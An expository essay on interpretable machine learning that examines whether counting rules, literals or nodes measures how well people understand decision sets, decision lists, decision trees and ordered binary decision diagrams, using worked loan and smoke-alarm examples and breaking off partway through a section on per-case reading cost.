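# Model size as a measure of how well people understand decision sets, decision lists and decision diagrams

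## What are rule models, and why is their size counted?

A rule model is a classifier made of explicit tests on the facts of a case, laid out so that a person can follow them on paper. Decision trees, decision sets, decision lists and ordered binary decision diagrams are all rule models. Machine learning researchers call them interpretable and recommend them where someone is accountable for the decision. For example, *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) tests its models on medical diagnoses, school students at risk of dropping out and defendants who might reoffend on bail.

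Interpretability is hard to measure, so researchers usually count a model's rules, literals, leaves or nodes instead. They then treat a model with a lower count as more readable. Whether it is more readable depends on the people reading it and what they are trying to do with it.

### Four ways to write one loan policy

A feature is an input variable of the model. All features below are binary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A literal tests one feature, as in "job = 1". A term joins literals with AND, so it applies to a case when all of them hold. These definitions follow *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study that covers all four models.

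Suppose a lender approves a loan when the applicant has at least two of three things: a job, savings and a guarantor. Ana has a job and a guarantor but no savings.

A **decision tree** is a branching sequence of feature tests that ends in leaves, and each leaf gives a class:

```
job?
  yes: savings?
         yes: approve
         no:  guarantor?   yes: approve   no: refuse
  no:  savings?
         yes: guarantor?   yes: approve   no: refuse
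         no:  refuse
```

For Ana the reader goes from job (yes) to savings (no) to guarantor (yes) and arrives at "approve".

A **decision set** is an unordered collection of if-then rules with a default class for cases that no rule covers:

```
IF job = 1     AND savings = 1    THEN approve
IF job = 1     AND guarantor = 1  THEN approve
IF savings = 1 AND guarantor = 1  THEN approve
DEFAULT: refuse
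```

The middle rule applies to Ana. The reader could have started anywhere, since the order of the rules has no effect.

A **decision list** looks similar, but its rules form an if-then-else chain, and the first rule that applies decides:

```
IF job = 1 AND savings = 1            THEN approve
ELSE IF job = 0 AND savings = 0       THEN refuse
ELSE IF guarantor = 1                 THEN approve
ELSE                                  refuse
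```

Ana fails the first two conditions and meets the third. The third rule would be wrong on its own, because an applicant with a guarantor and nothing else is refused under the second rule.

An **ordered binary decision diagram**, or OBDD, is a graph of feature tests whose branches can merge, and every path tests the features in the same order:

```
A. job?         yes: go to B      no: go to C
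B. savings?     yes: approve      no: go to D
C. savings?     yes: go to D      no: refuse
D. guarantor?   yes: approve      no: refuse
```

Ana's path is A, B, D, approve. The tree has two identical guarantor tests. The diagram has one, and two branches lead into it.

Rules in a decision set can conflict if they predict different classes. Ordyniak and colleagues prevent this by defining a decision set so that all its rules predict the same class and the default is the other class, but Lakkaraju and colleagues allow rules for different classes. If the lender in the loan example added "IF savings = 0 THEN refuse", Ana would match one rule for approval and one for refusal, and the model would need a tie-breaking function. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, either the tie-breaker or the default class settled between 14% and 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. They penalise overlap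 between rules for this reason, but they measure it only on the cases in the dataset. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that two rules can therefore still conflict on a new case. A reader who sees only the rules cannot tell which class the model would predict for such a case.

### Where the models come from

Two of the four models were first developed to solve problems that had little to do with human readers. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, wanted the largest class of concepts that a computer could learn efficiently from examples. Decision trees were already familiar, and Rivest proved that decision lists with at most *k* literals per rule can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. Half of the proof shows how to convert a tree into a list, by turning the path to each "1" leaf into a rule and ending the list with a default of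 0. Rivest also noted that a list has a simpler shape than a tree, because it runs in a single line, but that each step can hold a more complicated test. A list can be read as a general pattern preceded by its exceptions.

OBDDs come from chip design. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), took an existing kind of diagram and required every path to test the variables in one fixed order. Deleting any test whose two branches lead to the same place and merging duplicate parts then shrinks the graph. Bryant proved that each function has exactly one smallest graph for a given order, so an engineer can check whether two circuits compute the same thing by comparing their graphs. Somebody has to choose the order, though, and for some functions a bad choice makes the graph far larger. For integer multiplication, the graph grows exponentially with the length of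 the numbers under every order. The 1986 paper uses the term "function graphs"; the present name is in the title of Bryant (1992), *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*.

Oliver and Kohavi brought merging to machine learning in the 1990s with their decision graphs. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (Hu, Huguet and Siala, 2022) describes these graphs as a remedy for two faults of trees. One is replication, where the same subtree appears in several places, as the guarantor test does in the loan tree. The other is fragmentation, where a tree splits the training data so finely that only a few cases reach each leaf. With binary features and two classes, Kohavi's graphs are equivalent to OBDDs.

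Among these models, only decision sets were promoted mainly as easier for people to understand. Programs that learned unordered rules existed before 2016, when Lakkaraju and colleagues made this argument. They argued that each rule in a decision list applies only if none of the rules above it do. The loan list's third rule looks like a single literal, but in full it requires that the applicant does not have both a job and savings, does not lack both, and has a guarantor. Readers have to fill in more of these implied conditions for rules further down the list, and when there are several classes, some may appear only near the bottom.

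### What a reader may want to do with a model

"Understanding a model" can mean at least four tasks, and the loan policy is small enough to show how they come apart.

*Classifying a case* means working out by hand what the model predicts for it, as in the examples with Ana's application. Researchers also call this simulation.

*Explaining a prediction* means saying why the model made it, such as why Ana got her loan. *No silver bullet* treats this as a "WHY" question, whose answer should be a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and includes nothing superfluous. Ana's is "job and guarantor", because with those two she gets the loan whether or not she has savings. Her path in the tree also includes "no savings", which is true of her but irrelevant. In the decision list, the rule that decides her case mentions only the guarantor, which isn't enough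 to guarantee the loan. The decision set happens to give exactly the sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev hold that if a model is interpretable, a person should be able to find such answers by manual inspection, and they doubt that people can. A contrastive explanation identifies a change that would have altered the outcome, such as Ana losing her job or losing her guarantor.

*Verifying a claim* means checking a statement about all possible cases, such as "this lender never approves a person without a job". To check this claim with the decision set, the reader looks for an approving rule that is compatible with "job = 0", finds the third one, and rejects the claim. If the claim were true, the reader would have to go through every rule to be sure of it.

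*Judging the whole model* means deciding whether the policy is sensible and worth trusting. The most useful description for that purpose is probably "two out of three", but it doesn't appear in any of the four versions, so the reader has to work it out.

Any single count assigns the model one number for all four tasks.

### Why researchers count

The most obvious reason to count size is that a program can count a model's rules almost instantly, without recruiting participants, and a learning algorithm can minimise the count while it searches. Lakkaraju and colleagues include the number of rules and the number of literals per rule in their algorithm's objective. They justify this by asserting "a cognitive limit" on how complex an understandable model can be, and report up to 62% fewer rules than rival methods as evidence of interpretability. They also tested their models on people, which many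 papers do not do. Hu and colleagues equate interpretability with size in a parenthesis, glossing it as "lighter size". Manuel Proenca (2021), in *Robust rules for prediction and description*, considers a rule list interpretable as long as it has reasonably few rules.

Machine learning researchers were counting the size of models long before anyone measured comprehension. They preferred short models because of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. A learner that can choose among very many complicated models will usually find one that fits the accidents of its training data and predicts new cases badly. Rivest gives a related argument in terms of bits. If a class contains *N* functions, naming one of them takes about log₂ *N* bits. A labelled example supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least log₂ *N* examples on average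 to identify the right function. Three binary features allow 256 different loan policies, so naming one takes eight bits, and a learner that assumes nothing does have to see all eight kinds of applicant.

Minimum description length, an idea from a 1978 paper by Rissanen that Rivest cites, turns the razor into a sum. Imagine that a colleague has the features of every past applicant and needs the outcomes. One can send a model, followed by whatever extra information the colleague needs to recover the outcomes exactly. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

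total length = L(model) + L(outcomes, given the model and the features)

In the version that Manuel Proenca uses for rule lists with binary features, the first part is

L(model) = L(number of rules) + Σ over rules [ L(number of literals) + (number of literals) × log *m* ]

where *m* is the number of features and the lengths of the whole numbers come from a standard code. With 64 features and logarithms to base 2, each literal costs six bits. A rule with three literals costs 18 bits plus a few more to state that there are three, and it is worth adding only if it shortens the second part of the message by more than that. Two well-known learning programs, C4.5 for trees and RIPPER for rules, use the same principle to decide what to prune.

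This is a good argument about prediction, but it doesn't cover how people read the model. Under the formula, a literal about age counts as much as a literal about an obscure laboratory value. If removing a literal leaves a rule true of exactly the same cases, the shorter version always scores better, even when a doctor would have learned something from the extra literal. Short models were useful for other reasons, and it was convenient to assume that they were also easier to read.

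### Miller's seven

The third reason for counting size comes from psychology. Discussions of readable models often cite "seven plus or minus two" as the most that a person can take in, which would imply a maximum size for models rather than just a preference for small ones. The phrase comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of three kinds of experiments.

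In the first kind of experiment, people heard or saw one stimulus at a time and had to say which it was. Listeners identifying tones by number never confused two or three tones, but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenters added, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The limit was about five classes for loudness and about four for the saltiness of water. The second kind tested immediate memory. Experimenters read lists aloud at one item per second, and people could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five short English words. In the third kind, dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and people reported how many they saw. They made no errors with up to five or six dots.

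Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the three spans as one underlying limit, and thought the recurring seven was probably "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The memory limit applies to chunks, which are units familiar to the person, and one chunk can hold a great deal. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. A loan officer may likewise read "job = 1 AND savings = 1" as the single idea of a safe applicant, so the number of literals in a rule can differ from the number of chunks.

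The number seven has not held up well as a constant either. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three items when a person must attend to all of them at once. Cowan also prints an email in which Miller recalls commenting on the topic only when somebody "who apparently hadn't read it over-generalized the conclusions".

Reading a printed model differs from all three experiments because the reader can look back at any line, take as long as necessary, and ignore whatever does not bear on the case. Classifying Ana with the tree takes three tests, and would still take three if the other half of the tree were a hundred times larger. Memory does matter for some tasks, such as interpreting a later rule in a list while keeping in mind which earlier rules have failed. But that burden depends on the task, the layout and whether the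 reader has a pencil, and Miller's experiments do not establish how many rules are too many.

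## How is size defined, and can it be compared between model types?

Papers that report model size do not all count the same parts, so the size of even the lender's small policy depends on which parts are counted and which of the four versions is measured.

### The basic formulas

Ordyniak and colleagues define size as follows, where |*t*| is the number of literals in a term *t*:

- decision set: the sum of |*t*| over all rules, plus 1
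- decision list: the sum of (|*t*| + 1) over all rules
- OBDD: the number of nodes

The 1 in the first formula counts the default class. In a list, every rule gets its own 1, including the final "else", which has no literals. An OBDD's nodes include its two end points, one for each class. For trees, some papers count leaves and others count all nodes. When every test has two branches, this choice doesn't change which of two trees is larger, because a tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 tests and therefore 2*L* − 1 nodes.

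The loan policy's decision set has three rules with two literals each, so its size is 7. The decision list has rules with two, two, one and zero literals, so its size is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. The OBDD has four tests and two end points, so its size is 6 nodes. The tree's size is 6 if only leaves are counted, or 11 if all nodes are counted.

The diagram has the lowest size, 6, but that does not show it is the simplest version. A literal is a single condition, whereas a node in a diagram is a condition with two directions about where to go next, which the reader has to follow around the page. The formulas do not specify how many literals are equivalent to one node.

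Researchers also use the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the depth of a tree or diagram (the number of tests on its longest path) and the width of a diagram (the largest number of nodes in any one layer). Each measure leaves out something that another includes. A set of three rules can contain six literals or three hundred, and a tree of depth 6 can have between 7 and 64 leaves. Rule length and depth also affect how much a person reads to classify one case, which is different from the size of the whole model.

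### One function in every format

A slightly larger example shows how far the counts can drift apart. Suppose a building has three rooms with two smoke detectors each, and the alarm should sound when both detectors in any one room go off. With x1 and x2 in the first room, x3 and x4 in the second, and x5 and x6 in the third, the function is

(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) OR (x5 AND x6)

| Version | Unit | Size |
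|---|---|---|
| Decision set, rules for "alarm" | literals + 1 | 7 |
| Decision set, rules for "quiet" | literals + 1 | 25 |
| Decision list | literals + rules | 10 |
| OBDD, order x1, x2, x3, x4, x5, x6 | nodes | 8 |
| The same OBDD, with every feature tested on every path | nodes | 15 |
| OBDD, order x1, x3, x5, x2, x4, x6 | nodes | 16 |
| Decision tree, order x1 to x6 | leaves (nodes) | 15 (29) |

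The decision set needs one rule per room, such as "IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN alarm", with "quiet" as the default. Its size is six literals plus 1, or 7. Writing "else" between the same rules turns the set into a decision list of size 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. The two would look nearly identical on paper, so the difference comes almost entirely from the size formulas.

The first OBDD deals with one room at a time:

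```
A. x1?   yes: go to B    no: go to C
B. x2?   yes: alarm      no: go to C
C. x3?   yes: go to D    no: go to E
D. x4?   yes: alarm      no: go to E
E. x5?   yes: go to F    no: quiet
F. x6?   yes: alarm      no: quiet
```

Once a room turns out to be harmless, it no longer matters which of its detectors stayed silent, so all the paths that leave the room can lead to the same node. The diagram has 8 nodes, made up of six tests and two end points.

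If somebody checks the first detector in every room before any of the second ones, the order is x1, x3, x5, x2, x4, x6. After three tests, there are eight possible patterns of detectors that have gone off, and the diagram has to distinguish all eight because each requires different checks later. It therefore has one node for x1, two for x3 and four for x5. x2 matters only if x1 went off, and the diagram must then still distinguish the four possible results for x3 and x5, so x2 takes four nodes. By the same reasoning, x4 takes two nodes and x6 takes one. With the two end points, the total is 7 + 7 + 2 = 16 nodes. The function and the features are the same as before, so the change in order alone has doubled the size of the diagram.

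The tree can't merge paths, so it has to repeat checks. The first room is harmless if x1 is silent, or if x1 goes off and x2 doesn't. In both cases the reader still has to check the other two rooms, so the tree needs a separate copy of those checks for each case. Each copy then contains two copies of the checks for the third room. Hu and colleagues count this subtree replication among the faults of trees. If *L*(*n*) is the number of leaves for *n* rooms, then *L*(*n*) = 2*L*(*n* − 1) + 1, where the 1 is the "alarm" leaf for the first room. A tree for zero rooms has a single "quiet" leaf, so trees for one, two and three rooms have 3, 7 and 15 leaves. The three-room tree therefore has 14 tests and 29 nodes.

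The tree needs at least eight "quiet" leaves whatever order it tests the detectors in, even if different branches use different orders. There are eight cases in which exactly one detector has gone off in each room, and all eight should end at "quiet". Any two of these cases differ in at least one room, where, say, x1 has gone off in one case and x2 in the other. If both cases ended at the same leaf, the path to it could not have tested either detector in that room, because the result would have separated them. But then a case with both of that room's detectors going off could reach the same leaf, and the tree would wrongly label it "quiet". Each of the eight cases therefore needs its own leaf.

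The second row of the table follows from the same eight cases. If the rules predict "quiet" and the default is "alarm", each rule must name a silent detector in every room. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick these detectors, and no rule can cover two of the eight cases. Eight rules with three literals each give a size of 25. The definition of Ordyniak and colleagues leaves the default class open, so whoever writes the decision set can pick the smaller version, but a learner that must provide explicit rules for both classes cannot.

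The remaining row concerns complete OBDDs, in which every path tests every feature. Ordyniak and colleagues consider only these. Completing a diagram means putting back the redundant tests that Bryant's reduction removes. For the room-by-room order, x1 needs one node and x2 needs two, depending on whether x1 went off. x3 needs two nodes because the alarm is either already certain or still open. x4 needs three, one for when the alarm is certain and two for when it is open, depending on whether x3 went off. In the third room, x5 likewise needs two nodes and x6 needs three. That makes 13 tests and two end points, so the 8 nodes become 15. None of the seven additional tests affects a prediction. Ordyniak and colleagues can ignore the difference because the conversion takes polynomial time, but anyone who compares node counts from two papers should check which kind of diagram each one uses.

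The decision set, the list and the first OBDD each have six tests that a reader would see on the page, although their official sizes are 7, 10 and 8. The tree has 14 such tests.

### How the gaps grow

With *n* rooms, the decision set has size 2*n* + 1 and the list has size 3*n* + 1. The room-by-room OBDD has two tests per room and two end points, so it has 2*n* + 2 nodes, or 5*n* in its complete form. In the bad order, the OBDD needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 nodes to test the first detectors, the same number to test the second detectors, and two end points, for a total of 2^(*n*+1). The tree has 2^(*n*+1) − 1 leaves. For ten rooms, the decision set has size 21, the room-by-room OBDD has 22 nodes, the OBDD in the bad order has 2,048 nodes, and the tree has 2,047 leaves.

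Succinctness is the general term for such comparisons. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, call one language at least as succinct as another if there is a polynomial *p* such that anything of size *s* in the second language has an equivalent of size at most *p*(*s*) in the first. The equivalent only has to exist, and finding it may take a long time. They compare more than a dozen languages this way, including OBDDs and DNF. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, and it corresponds to a decision set whose rules all predict the same class.

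Neither decision sets nor OBDDs are smaller in general. An OBDD can be much smaller for parity, a function that is 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Flipping any single feature changes the answer, so every rule in a decision set has to mention all the features and covers only one case. With six features there are 32 odd cases, so the decision set needs 32 rules and has a size of 193. An OBDD only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. It needs one node for the first feature, two for each of the other five, and two end points, which makes 13. A decision set can be much smaller for a function whose features record which points in a network are connected, and which tests whether the network contains a certain kind of fully linked group. Darwiche and Marquis cite a proof that, for suitable group sizes, every OBDD for this function is exponentially large, although the number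 of rules a decision set needs grows only with the cube of the number of points.

Their languages do not include decision trees or decision lists, but trees can be partly compared with decision sets. Any tree can be converted into a decision set without growing much, using the steps Rivest used to convert trees into lists. In the other direction, the alarm function has a decision set of size 2*n* + 1 but requires a tree with at least 2^*n* leaves.

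These results concern worst-case functions and do not show how often such functions occur. Bryant noted in 1986 that OBDDs can be exponentially large, but that many functions from typical applications have OBDDs of reasonable size. Multiplication is the well-known exception. In lecture notes, Bryant reports 40,563,945 nodes for a 16-bit multiplier, and each additional bit multiplies that number by about 2.86. The typical applications were mostly circuits, though, and the same might not hold for a policy that a machine learning program extracts from hospital records.

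Succinctness also ignores differences that a reader would notice at once. If one language always needed the square of the size that another needs, the two would count as equally succinct, even though 400 rules take longer to read than 20. For the same reason, succinctness is insensitive to the details of how size is counted. Darwiche and Marquis write every model as a graph of ANDs and ORs and count its edges. In that form the alarm's decision set has 9 edges. Each test in an OBDD becomes an OR of two ANDs with six edges in all, so the room-by-room diagram has 36. Ordyniak and colleagues' formulas give the same two models sizes of 7 and 8. The two measures are equivalent for comparing succinctness, but they give different answers to a person who wants to know which model is shorter. The diagram is four times as long as the decision set when measured in edges, and about the same length under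 Ordyniak and colleagues' formulas.

Darwiche and Marquis do not offer succinctness as a measure of readability, and they do not address what makes a language readable. They do distinguish languages that people can be expected to read and write "with some ease" from languages that are merely good for computation, and they point out that some of the most powerful of the latter are unsuitable for people.

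### Counting rules or counting literals

Even within one model type, where the units are the same, researchers can disagree about which parts matter. In 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues published a learner that looks for the decision set with the fewest rules and breaks ties by the fewest literals. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) argues that this gets the priorities wrong. Three rules with 100 literals each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each, but a learner that puts the number of rules first would choose the three. The paper proposes minimising the total size instead, counting each rule as its literals plus 1 for the class. By that measure the three long rules have a size of 303 and the five shorter ones 105.

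Yu and colleagues also argue that a reader explains a prediction by pointing to one rule, so the length of that rule matters far more than the number of other rules. I think this is right about explanations, but it supports short rules rather than a small total. A set of three rules with 20 literals each has a smaller total than a set of 20 rules with five literals each, 63 against 120, but the set of 20 gives a much shorter explanation for every case it covers. Yu and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they suggest average rule length, possibly weighted, as a measure for future work.

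Their definition also differs from that of Ordyniak and colleagues in that they want explicit rules for every class, because a default leaves the reader with no rule to point to. If "quiet" were the default, explaining why the alarm is quiet would require showing that every alarm rule fails. However, explicit rules can make the model larger. For the alarm function, the three "alarm" rules count 3 each and the eight "quiet" rules count 4 each, for a total of 41. The same function had size 7 when one class could be the default.

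To test their approach, Yu and colleagues took 71 public datasets, prepared each in three ways and split each version into five pairs of training and test data. This gave 1,065 learning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. They were mainly interested in "sparse" decision sets, which may misclassify some training examples in exchange for being smaller:

| Learner | Average size | Average test accuracy |
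|---|---|---|
| Sparse, minimising total literals | 4.18 | 60.91% |
| Sparse, minimising rules first | 14.52 | 61.23% |
| RIPPER, a fast heuristic | 35.14 | 68.13% |

A problem counts as 0% accuracy if the learner ran out of time. On these figures, decision sets learned by minimising literals are less than a third the size of those learned by minimising rules first, with practically the same accuracy.

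However, there are two reasons to discount this result. In more than 400 of the problems, the literal-minimising learner returned a decision set of size 1, the smallest possible. A decision set of this size is a class label with no conditions. It predicts the same class for everybody, so a reader learns nothing from it about how the features relate to the outcome. In almost 400 other problems, the decision set had size 3. The two sparse learners also used different penalties, one per literal and one per rule. Yu and colleagues do not treat the settings as equivalent, so part of the gap may come from the settings rather than the choice of measure.

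The loss in accuracy is also larger than it appears in the table. On the problems that every learner solved, decision sets that fit the training data perfectly scored 85.89% on test data and RIPPER scored 80.50%, while the small sparse sets scored 67.42%. But a perfect set with the smallest total is hard to find, and one version of the learner found one for only 196 of the 1,065 problems.

The paper assumes that smaller decision sets are easier to understand and doesn't test this on people. Its experiments measure how well the learners keep decision sets small.

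### Size as a limit and as a price

One way for a learner to control size is to set a limit and look for the best model within it. Yu and colleagues do this for perfect decision sets by using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether a set of size *N* exists. The formula describes a row of *N* slots. Each slot holds either a literal or a class label, and a label ends the current rule. Further conditions track which training examples satisfy the rule so far, and require every example to satisfy at least one complete rule and none for the wrong class. The search starts at *N* = 1 and goes up by one after each failure. On their example dataset of eight items, it fails six times and succeeds at size 7. Starting in the middle and halving the range could be slower, because the work can grow exponentially with *N* and one guess that is too high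 might use up all the available time.

The other way is to put a price on size. The sparse learner minimises

(number of misclassified examples) + Λ × (number of slots used)

where Λ is a fraction λ of the number of training examples, rounded up. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.005, each slot costs as much as five errors, so an additional literal has to prevent more than five of them to be worth adding. At λ = 0.05 it has to prevent more than 50. The average size of 4.18 comes from the highest of the three prices that Yu and colleagues tried.

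In *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification*, Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) both limit and penalise size. They fix the number of layers in the diagram and the maximum number of nodes in each layer before learning starts. One of their layouts has four layers with room for 1, 2, 4 and 8 tests, and another has eight layers with room for one test in the first and two in each of the rest. Both allow at most 15 tests, but a case can pass through eight of them in the narrow layout and only four in the wide one. The learner minimises the share of misclassified cases plus α/14 for every test beyond the first. With 1,000 training cases, an extra test has to correct at least 72 cases to lower this total when α = 1, but only one when α = 0.01.

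Florio and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset, based on accuracy on held-out data. They chose the lowest of their five values most often. Choosing α by accuracy is a sensible way to build an accurate classifier, but the resulting size reflects how much detail the data can support and does not account for how much a reader can take in.

Hu and colleagues limit depth, which in an OBDD also limits the number of features, because all paths follow the same order. Cabodi and colleagues had minimised the number of nodes in 2021, but Hu and colleagues prefer to limit depth because a diagram with few nodes can still be deep and use many features. The people who build these learners therefore disagree about which measure of size to minimise.

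### The sizes of learned trees and diagrams

Hu and colleagues compared learned diagrams with learned trees on 15 datasets, using the same type of solver and the same depth limits, from 2 to 6. They report that the diagrams always had fewer nodes, that the gap widened with depth, and that accuracy was close in most cases. Their node counts include end points and leaves, which strongly affects the comparison because a diagram has two end points whatever its size, while a tree gains a leaf with every test. The following table therefore adds the number of tests, calculated by subtracting 2 from a diagram's node count, or by subtracting 1 from a tree's and halving the result. All figures are averages at depth 6, with the diagram first and the tree second.

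| Dataset | Nodes | Tests only | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| anneal | 14.68 / 39.16 | 12.68 / 19.08 | 83.70% / 85.76% |
| cancer | 14.80 / 45.72 | 12.80 / 22.36 | 94.35% / 93.41% |
| mushroom | 14.60 / 27.56 | 12.60 / 13.28 | 97.10% / 100% |
| australian | 17.32 / 27.08 | 15.32 / 13.04 | 85.70% / 84.84% |
| tic-tac-toe | 24.16 / 38.12 | 22.16 / 18.56 | 80.08% / 80.86% |

On "anneal", the tree has 2.7 times as many nodes as the diagram but only 1.5 times as many tests. Counting tests instead of nodes nearly eliminates the diagram's advantage on "mushroom" and reverses it on "australian" and "tic-tac-toe". The depth-6 diagrams contain more tests than the trees on five of the 15 datasets, though the difference is negligible on one of the five. Whether leaves should count is debatable, because they take up space on the page but a leaf that reads "refuse" takes less work to understand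 than a test.

Other complications affect the comparison, and they don't all favour the same model type. Both learners maximised accuracy within a depth limit and did not try to minimise nodes. As a result, some of the trees contain useless splits, which Hu and colleagues noticed on two datasets at depth 2. A learner that penalised nodes would have removed them. However, a tree has more freedom than a diagram of the same depth because each branch can test different features. A depth-6 diagram can use at most six features, whereas the trees for "anneal" used 17 on average. This freedom made a large difference at depth 2 on "kr-vs-kp", a dataset of chess endgames, where trees with three features reached 86.92% accuracy on test data and diagrams with two features reached 77.01%.

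Florio and colleagues also compared optimal trees with optimal diagrams and describe the diagrams as more parsimonious, but they report no average sizes. Both types could have up to 15 tests. They show one tree and one diagram for a dataset of teaching evaluations, each with seven tests. The diagram spreads the training examples more evenly across its tests, while some tests in the tree receive only a small fraction of them. Node counts don't measure this difference, even though readers have less reason to trust a test based on only a few examples.

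Decision diagrams in which different paths may test features in different orders are more flexible than ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which use the same order on every path. A fixed order makes learning harder because finding a good one is a difficult optimisation problem.

### Numbers that become yes-or-no features

All the formulas so far assume binary features, but most real data contain quantities such as age or blood pressure, which have to be encoded before size can be counted. The same policy can have different sizes under different encodings. For example, a policy might approve applicants who are aged 30 to 49 and have savings. If the format allows a range as a condition, this takes one rule with two literals. If the features are thresholds, the rule has three literals: "at least 30" must be 1, "at least 50" must be 0, and "savings" must be 1. With a separate feature for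 each ten-year bracket, the obvious version has two rules, one for people in their thirties and one for people in their forties, with four literals in total. With five-year brackets, it has four rules and eight literals.

Such translations can multiply the number of features. In Hu and colleagues' work, the nine features of the "cancer" dataset become 89 binary features, and the 60 features of "splice-1" become 287. A limit of six features then means six binary features, several of which may be about the same measurement. The formulas also don't capture how thresholds depend on each other. A reader knows without checking that anyone who is at least 50 is also at least 30, but a complete OBDD tests both thresholds on every path. Yu and colleagues prepared each of their datasets with two, three and four values per numeric feature, and their average sizes combine all three versions.

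Florio and colleagues avoid the translation for numeric features. In the simpler form of their models, each test compares one feature with a threshold that the learner picks freely. In the other form, each test compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. Their diagrams were more accurate than trees with weighted sums, by 1.9 percentage points on average over 18 datasets, and about as accurate with single-feature tests. Each weighted sum still counts as one node. On a dataset with 30 features, such as one of their breast cancer datasets, a diagram with seven such tests can contain 210 weights.

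## How much of a model must someone read to classify one case?

A person who classifies a case by hand usually reads only part of the model, so the model's total size can be a poor guide to how much work that takes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path from the root to a leaf. If every path in a binary tree has ten tests, the tree has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes, but classifying one applicant still takes ten tests. Lipton therefore suggested two versions of simulatability, which is how easily a person can simulate a model. One depends on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

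### Following a case through each model

In a tree or an OBDD, the reader follows one path and can ignore the rest. Merging branches makes a diagram smaller without shortening its paths. The smoke alarm's 29-node tree and its 8-node diagram test the same detectors in the same order, so every case takes the same number of tests in both. The 16-node diagram with the bad order also never takes more than six tests. If all combinations of detectors are equally likely, the average is 3.47 tests with the 8-node diagram and 4.16 with the 16-node one, so doubling the nodes adds about 20% to the average number of tests. The complete version of the room-by-room diagram has 15 nodes, one fewer than the diagram with the bad order, but it always takes six tests.

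In a decision list, the reader has to reject every earlier rule before using a later one. One false literal is enough to reject a rule, but accepting a rule means checking all its literals. The reader therefore checks at most all the literals in the rules up to and including the deciding one, and may check fewer by happening to try the false literals first.

How much of a decision set someone must read depends on whether its rules can predict different classes. In the sets that Ordyniak and colleagues define, all rules predict the same class, so the reader can stop at the first rule that applies. For Ana, who has a job and a guarantor, that could be the first rule the reader looks at. For an applicant who has only savings, the reader must rule out all three rules before applying the default. Refusals therefore take more work than approvals, even though "DEFAULT: refuse" is the shortest line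 in the model.

If the rules can predict different classes, the reader has to find every rule that applies and then settle any conflict. Otero and Freitas (2016), in *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, describe two ways to settle it. In rule selection, the reader uses the applicable rule with the highest quality score. In rule aggregation, the reader adds up the training examples of each class covered by the applicable rules and picks the class with the largest total. In their example, two rules for class Y cover seven and four training examples, all of class Y, and a rule for class N covers one example of Y and five of N. The totals are 12 for Y and 5 for N, so the prediction is Y. The reader needs each rule's class counts for this, but the usual size formulas leave them out.

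In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) consider trees inherently more interpretable than other rule models because exactly one path fits each case and no voting is necessary. They also measure the complexity of a single prediction separately from that of the whole model. For a prediction by a rule model, they count the conditions in the active rule. This count understates the work of classifying a case by hand, because the reader has to find the active rule first.

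### Two lists of the same size

The order of the rules can change the amount of reading a great deal without changing the size of a list. Suppose a lender treats existing customers differently from new ones:

```
IF customer = 1 AND arrears = 0          THEN approve
ELSE IF customer = 1 AND arrears = 1     THEN refuse
ELSE IF customer = 0 AND guarantor = 1   THEN approve
ELSE                                     refuse
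```

No applicant can match two of these rules, so the lender could also write them in reverse:

```
IF customer = 0 AND guarantor = 1        THEN approve
ELSE IF customer = 1 AND arrears = 1     THEN refuse
ELSE IF customer = 1 AND arrears = 0     THEN approve
ELSE                                     refuse
```

Both lists make the same predictions, and both have size 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. Now suppose that 70% of applicants are customers without arrears, 20% are customers with arrears, and 10% are new applicants with a guarantor. Nobody else applies, so the default is never needed. The deciding rule is complete after two, four or six literals, depending on its position, and the average number of literals to check is at most

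- original order: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.8
- reverse order: 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2

A reader who works from left to right and drops each rule at its first false literal needs 2.6 and 4.3 checks on average, which is a smaller but still large gap. Written as a tree, the policy tests "customer" first and then either arrears or a guarantor, so every case takes two tests.

### Measures of reading per case

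Otero and Freitas proposed **prediction-explanation size** because model size doesn't reflect how the rules produce a prediction. Their measure is the average number of conditions evaluated per prediction over the test cases. For a decision list, they count every condition from the first rule through the deciding rule. If a list has three rules with three conditions each and the second rule decides, the count is six. For a decision set, they count only the conditions in the winning rule if one rule is selected, or those in all the applicable rules if the rules are aggregated.

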